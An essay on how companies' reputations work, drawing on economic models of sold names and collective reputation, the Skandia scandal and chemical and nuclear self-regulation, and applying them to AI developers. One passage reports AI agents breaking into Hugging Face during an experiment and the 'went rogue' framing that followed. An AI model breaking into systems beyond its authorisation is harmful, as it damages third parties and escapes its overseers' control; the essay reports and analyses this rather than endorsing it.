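A company's owners can sell it with its reputation attached. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is their name. In the model, if customers can't see when a firm changes hands, names are always traded, and good firms are never the only buyers of good names.

A company's name can be sold, and careless firms have reason to buy good ones. If only careful firms bought good names, customers would trust those names completely and pay the top price. A careless firm could then buy one and collect that price until its customers noticed the difference. A careful firm might prefer to buy a middling name, because an excellent one leaves it little room to improve.

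The model fits the best-known AI companies poorly because the press reports their takeovers. OpenAI, for example, gave notice to Cursor two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor. Customers are more likely to miss a new owner at a small data supplier or a new maintainer of a free software package.

Customers may not notice when a company's staff changes. Suppose an AI developer earned its reputation through careful testing, and most of the testers then left. Customers would see the same name, owner and contract, and would keep trusting the work even though different people were doing it.

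*Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008), a survey of the economic theory, describes the empirical literature as somewhat sparse. A direct test would compare takeovers that customers knew about with takeovers they didn't. When a careless buyer takes over a company, the price customers pay should fall at once if they know about the sale, but only when the product gets worse if they don't. Some Andersen clients followed their auditors to new firms. This suggests that buyers look past a company's name when they know who does the work, but few customers of an AI developer know who tested its model.

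### Why a bad record can outlast the culprits

Dismissing the people responsible for a failure may not restore a company's reputation. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) models a firm whose customers can see the average quality of its past products but not who made each one. Customers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, and the workers share the income. Some workers are always careful, some never are, and the rest are opportunists who take care only when they gain from it. The firm catches some of the careless workers and dismisses them.

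The numbers in this example are invented. A good item is worth $10 to a customer and a bad one $2. Careful work takes an opportunist effort worth $4 per item, and careless workers keep their jobs half as long as others. Of the firm's hires, 30% are always careful, 10% are never careful, and 60% are opportunists. The table shows average gains per period, counting nothing after a dismissal.

| | Opportunists are careful | Opportunists are careless |
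|---|---|---|
| Price customers pay | $9.58 | $5.69 |
| Opportunist's gain from careful work | $5.58 | $1.69 |
| Opportunist's gain from careless work | $4.79 | $2.85 |

Two firms that hire from the same pool of people can keep opposite reputations indefinitely. The trusted firm pays well enough that opportunists are careful in order to keep their jobs, so customers are right to trust them. The distrusted firm pays too little to give opportunists that incentive.

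Suppose managers at the trusted firm become lax for a while. Workers who cut corners in that period may be found out later whatever they do next, so they have less reason to reform and keep cutting corners. Customers pay less, which makes the job less valuable, and new recruits who had no part in the original lapse start cutting corners too. In Tirole's example, the firm never recovers if it dismisses only the workers it has evidence against. It would have to dismiss everyone, including honest workers. Tirole does not claim that this holds in general.

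*The Dynamics of Collective Reputation* (Levin, 2009) added random changes in conditions to the model. A group with a strong reputation could keep it even as conditions became unfavourable, while better conditions might not help a group with a poor one. If this also applies to AI developers, a trusted developer might stay careful for some time under growing commercial pressure, while a distrusted one might benefit little from better safety tools.

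Unlike Tirole's firm, an AI developer can withdraw a faulty model and replace every copy at once, which is like dismissing a whole workforce at little expense. But the people who trained and tested the old model usually stay, and a customer who blames them for the fault has little reason to trust the replacement.

Skandia, a Swedish insurance company, went through several scandals in the early 2000s, and its chief executive and board lost their jobs, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's website. Greve, who studied the case, writes that Skandia took three years to recover. Some of that time may have passed before the leaders left, so three years is only a rough measure of how long distrust lasts after the people responsible are gone. Still, Skandia recovered, presumably without replacing its whole staff, so Tirole's most pessimistic result doesn't apply to every company.

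### Trusted for one thing and not another

Bar-Isaac and Tadelis advise researchers to ask "reputation for what". They distinguish beliefs about a seller's ability from beliefs about how the seller will choose to behave. A customer may think an AI developer has brilliant engineers but doubt that its managers would let them delay a launch.

Customers learn about some qualities much faster than others. Suppose a reliable model gives a wrong answer 1% of the time and an unreliable one 10% of the time. After 100 answers, a customer can usually tell which one it has. Now suppose a careful developer has a serious accident in 1% of years and a careless one in 10%, and the customer initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be either. A year without an accident should lower the customer's estimate of the chance that the developer is careless only from 50% to 48%, while a year with one should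 raise it to 91%. Until something goes wrong, a developer's good reputation for safety may therefore rest on very little evidence, far less than a good reputation for reliability can.

A company also has divisions that do different work, and one could be trustworthy while another is not. Skandia's scandals concerned the insurance company. In one, the press revealed that close relatives of its top managers had rented apartments very cheaply. Customers of the mutual fund subsidiary withdrew their money even though the subsidiary had done nothing wrong, INSEAD Knowledge reports. Similarly, OpenAI's assurance that the July attack did not affect its products may not have persuaded every customer, even if it was correct.

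A researcher could measure how far AI buyers separate a developer's reliability, safety and honesty by asking the same buyers to rate each quality before and after an accident. If all three ratings fell after a failure that affected only bystanders, the buyers would probably be relying on one general opinion of the company.

### Passing on the blame

After a failure, a company can blame a supplier, an executive who has left, or the AI system itself. In a literature review, *Unethical Behaviour of Organisations from a Social Network Perspective*, Grzesiuk (2016) notes that research on misconduct usually assumes that audiences treat the acts of an organisation's agents as its own. If that assumption holds, such excuses should achieve little. Grzesiuk adds that the assumption may be controversial, though social scientists have relied on it since the 1960s.

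The review also lists ways of excusing wrongdoing that criminologists first described in individuals. People deny responsibility by calling the act an accident, deny that it did any harm, or claim the victim deserved it. They also question their critics' motives, or say they acted out of loyalty to a smaller group. Grzesiuk treats these excuses as part of an organisation's culture, which makes guilt seem less serious to its members. Even an excuse that no customer believes could therefore do damage, because engineers who accept that "the model did it" have less reason to fix their own procedures.

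Some critics thought that OpenAI shifted blame to its agents after they broke into Hugging Face. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that talk of an AI "going rogue" implied that OpenAI's experiment was not at fault. Yet the company had instructed the model to behave like a hacker. National news coverage mostly repeated the announcement's framing, and one headline described the technology as having "acted on its own". This is evidence that the framing spread, but not that any partner blamed OpenAI less. OpenAI also accepted responsibility for the attack and later admitted that it should have reacted sooner.

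The three excuses should affect a partner's estimate of p, the chance of another failure, differently. Blaming a supplier can lower the estimate if the developer replaces the supplier or starts checking its work, and blaming a former executive can lower it if that person made the bad decision alone. Blaming the model is less reassuring because the customer is buying the model.

The cases don't show whether blame-shifting works. Mercor could point to the attack on LiteLLM, but Meta paused its work with Mercor anyway, while other laboratories stayed. Grzesiuk reports that high status and close ties can protect an organisation from sanctions, so a famous developer that blames a supplier and keeps its customers may have kept them because of its status.

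An experiment could separate these explanations. Professional buyers would read different accounts of the same accident, with the blame placed on a supplier, a former executive or the model, or with the company taking full responsibility. They would then decide whether to renew their contracts and at what price. The researchers would also have to vary how famous the developer was.

### When innocent companies share the damage

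The Skandia scandal also hurt companies that had no connection with Skandia. In *Undeserved Loss* (2009), Stefan Jonsson, Henrich Greve and Takako Fujiwara-Greve found that customers punished fund companies owned by other, innocent insurers, apparently just because Skandia's fund business was also owned by an insurer.

Each mention of the scandal in the press led customers to withdraw more money. Greve suggests this happened either because more people heard about the scandal or because more of those who already knew lost patience. If coverage only informs new people, it should stop mattering once everybody has heard. But if repeated coverage makes people lose patience, an AI developer has good reason to publish all its bad news at once instead of letting it come out over several months.

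Fund managers who suffered large withdrawals did not go on to earn lower returns, so the customers who left were not avoiding bad investors. Some missed periods of better-than-average returns by leaving. The customers may have worried instead about dishonesty, which a fund's returns might not reveal.

Investors can usually sell a mutual fund at little cost, but a business may need months to replace an AI model and may distrust the alternatives just as much. If one AI developer's safety failure harms other developers, the harm is therefore more likely to show up as stricter laws, more expensive insurance or fewer new customers than as existing customers rushing to leave a company that was not at fault.

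### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

If the public judges an industry by its worst company, the other companies have reason to restrain that company. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members in industries that citizens and governments regard as inherently unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

The share of people with a favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to King and Lenox in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Several accidents contributed, above all the one at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

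In October 1989 the chemical industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes containing more than 100 management practices. Its roughly 180 member firms all had to adopt it. The codes specified what procedures companies had to have but not how far they had to cut pollution. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, with no outside check required. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist": it could expel a persistent offender but had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the programme's requirements.

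King and Lenox compared the toxicity-weighted emissions of members and non-members from 1987 to 1996. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size, its sector and the year, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. Companies with dirtier plants than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

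The evidence that the programme didn't speed up its members' improvement is stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down. Members' slower improvement was statistically significant when King and Lenox compared different companies with one another, but not when they controlled for lasting differences between companies. The second method depends on companies that joined or left during the study, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

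The industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. Membership could also work as a "smoke screen", since careless companies were harder to identify once they had adopted the same code as careful ones.

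In its reply to the research, quoted in the Duke Chronicle (2002), the industry said it had since replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme that outsiders verify.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who studied the institute and judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

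The institute could threaten to report a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that oversees reactors, while the chemical association had no similar threat. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member. The commission then made its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute also had fewer companies to watch than the chemical association, and regulation had reduced competition between them, so a company that spent money on safety had less to fear from a rival that didn't.

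Because there were several advantages at once, it's hard to tell how much the inspections achieved by themselves. King and Lenox conclude that an industry probably needs penalties, and that "informed outsiders" should impose them. They suggest regulators and independent certifiers, and possibly the press and campaign groups, which can publish companies' records.

### Which one AI developers resemble

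AI developers share a reputation too, as Anthropic acknowledged when it warned investors about accidents at other laboratories. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to support safety research and share good practice. In its aims, the forum is more like the chemical association's workshops for its members than the nuclear institute's assessments. The table compares the two older programmes with how AI developers handled the failures of 2026.

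| | Nuclear institute | Responsible Care in the 1990s | AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | The institute, with a regulator behind it | Each company inspects itself | The developer, with outsiders it invites |
| Main penalty | A regulator can close the plant | Embarrassment in front of other members | Bad publicity and demands from partners |
| Number of companies | Small | About 180 | A handful of leading ones |
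| Competition | Limited by regulation | Stronger | Intense |

The AI industry is closer to the nuclear industry in size, but closer to the chemical industry in most ways that seem to matter. The METR researchers who examined the attack on Hugging Face were fairly well-informed outsiders, but they depended on OpenAI for access, and no agency with the power to close a laboratory backed them.

Excluding a careless developer from a joint body would be a mild punishment if the developer could still sell its models. Cutting off its access to chips or computing power would hurt it far more. But King and Lenox note that competition law often restricts how far members of an industry can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. Rivals that jointly cut off a competitor might end up in court even if their concern about safety was sincere, which is another reason to leave penalties to a regulator.

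The largest companies have the most reason to pay for a shared reputation. If a major accident cost the AI industry $20bn in lost trust, spread in proportion to sales, a developer with 40% of sales would lose $8bn and one with 1% would lose $200m. The larger company might pay for joint safety work even if others contributed nothing, while the smaller one would be tempted to sign a safety pledge and do little else. Dirtier companies joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme, which is another reason not to treat a signature as proof that a company is careful.

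To test an AI pledge the way King and Lenox tested Responsible Care, researchers would compare serious incidents, adjusted for usage, between developers that signed and developers that didn't. If every leading developer signs, researchers will have no suitable comparison group. It would help if the pledge took effect at different companies at different times.

### People have group reputations too

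The contrast between companies and individuals is easy to exaggerate. Tirole starts from the reputations of countries and of ethnic and religious groups, and notes in his conclusion that everyone belongs to several groups. His first model concerns individuals in a corrupt society, where young people inherit the suspicion their elders earned and so gain little from being honest. The model of the firm uses almost the same mathematics. Levin finds that the same mechanism could explain why discrimination persists.

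Being judged by a group, having several audiences and shifting blame are differences of degree between companies and people. A surgeon's patients may be grateful to her while her colleagues dread working with her. People blame others for their mistakes, and some move to another town or change their names. A personal reputation can also become part of a company's, as Anthropic's warning about its chief executive shows.

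A company's reputation, unlike a person's, can be sold to a stranger and can last while other people gradually take over the work.

Punishment also reaches individuals inside a company less directly. In Tirole's model of corruption, a trading partner who learns about a person's past can refuse to trust that person. A car buyer doesn't know who built the car and can only stop buying the brand, so the manufacturer has to find the careless worker and dismiss them. Customers who leave an AI developer after an accident also depend on its managers to find the person responsible. If the managers dismiss a junior engineer who had no say over the launch date, the company loses sales but the person who took the risk is unaffected.
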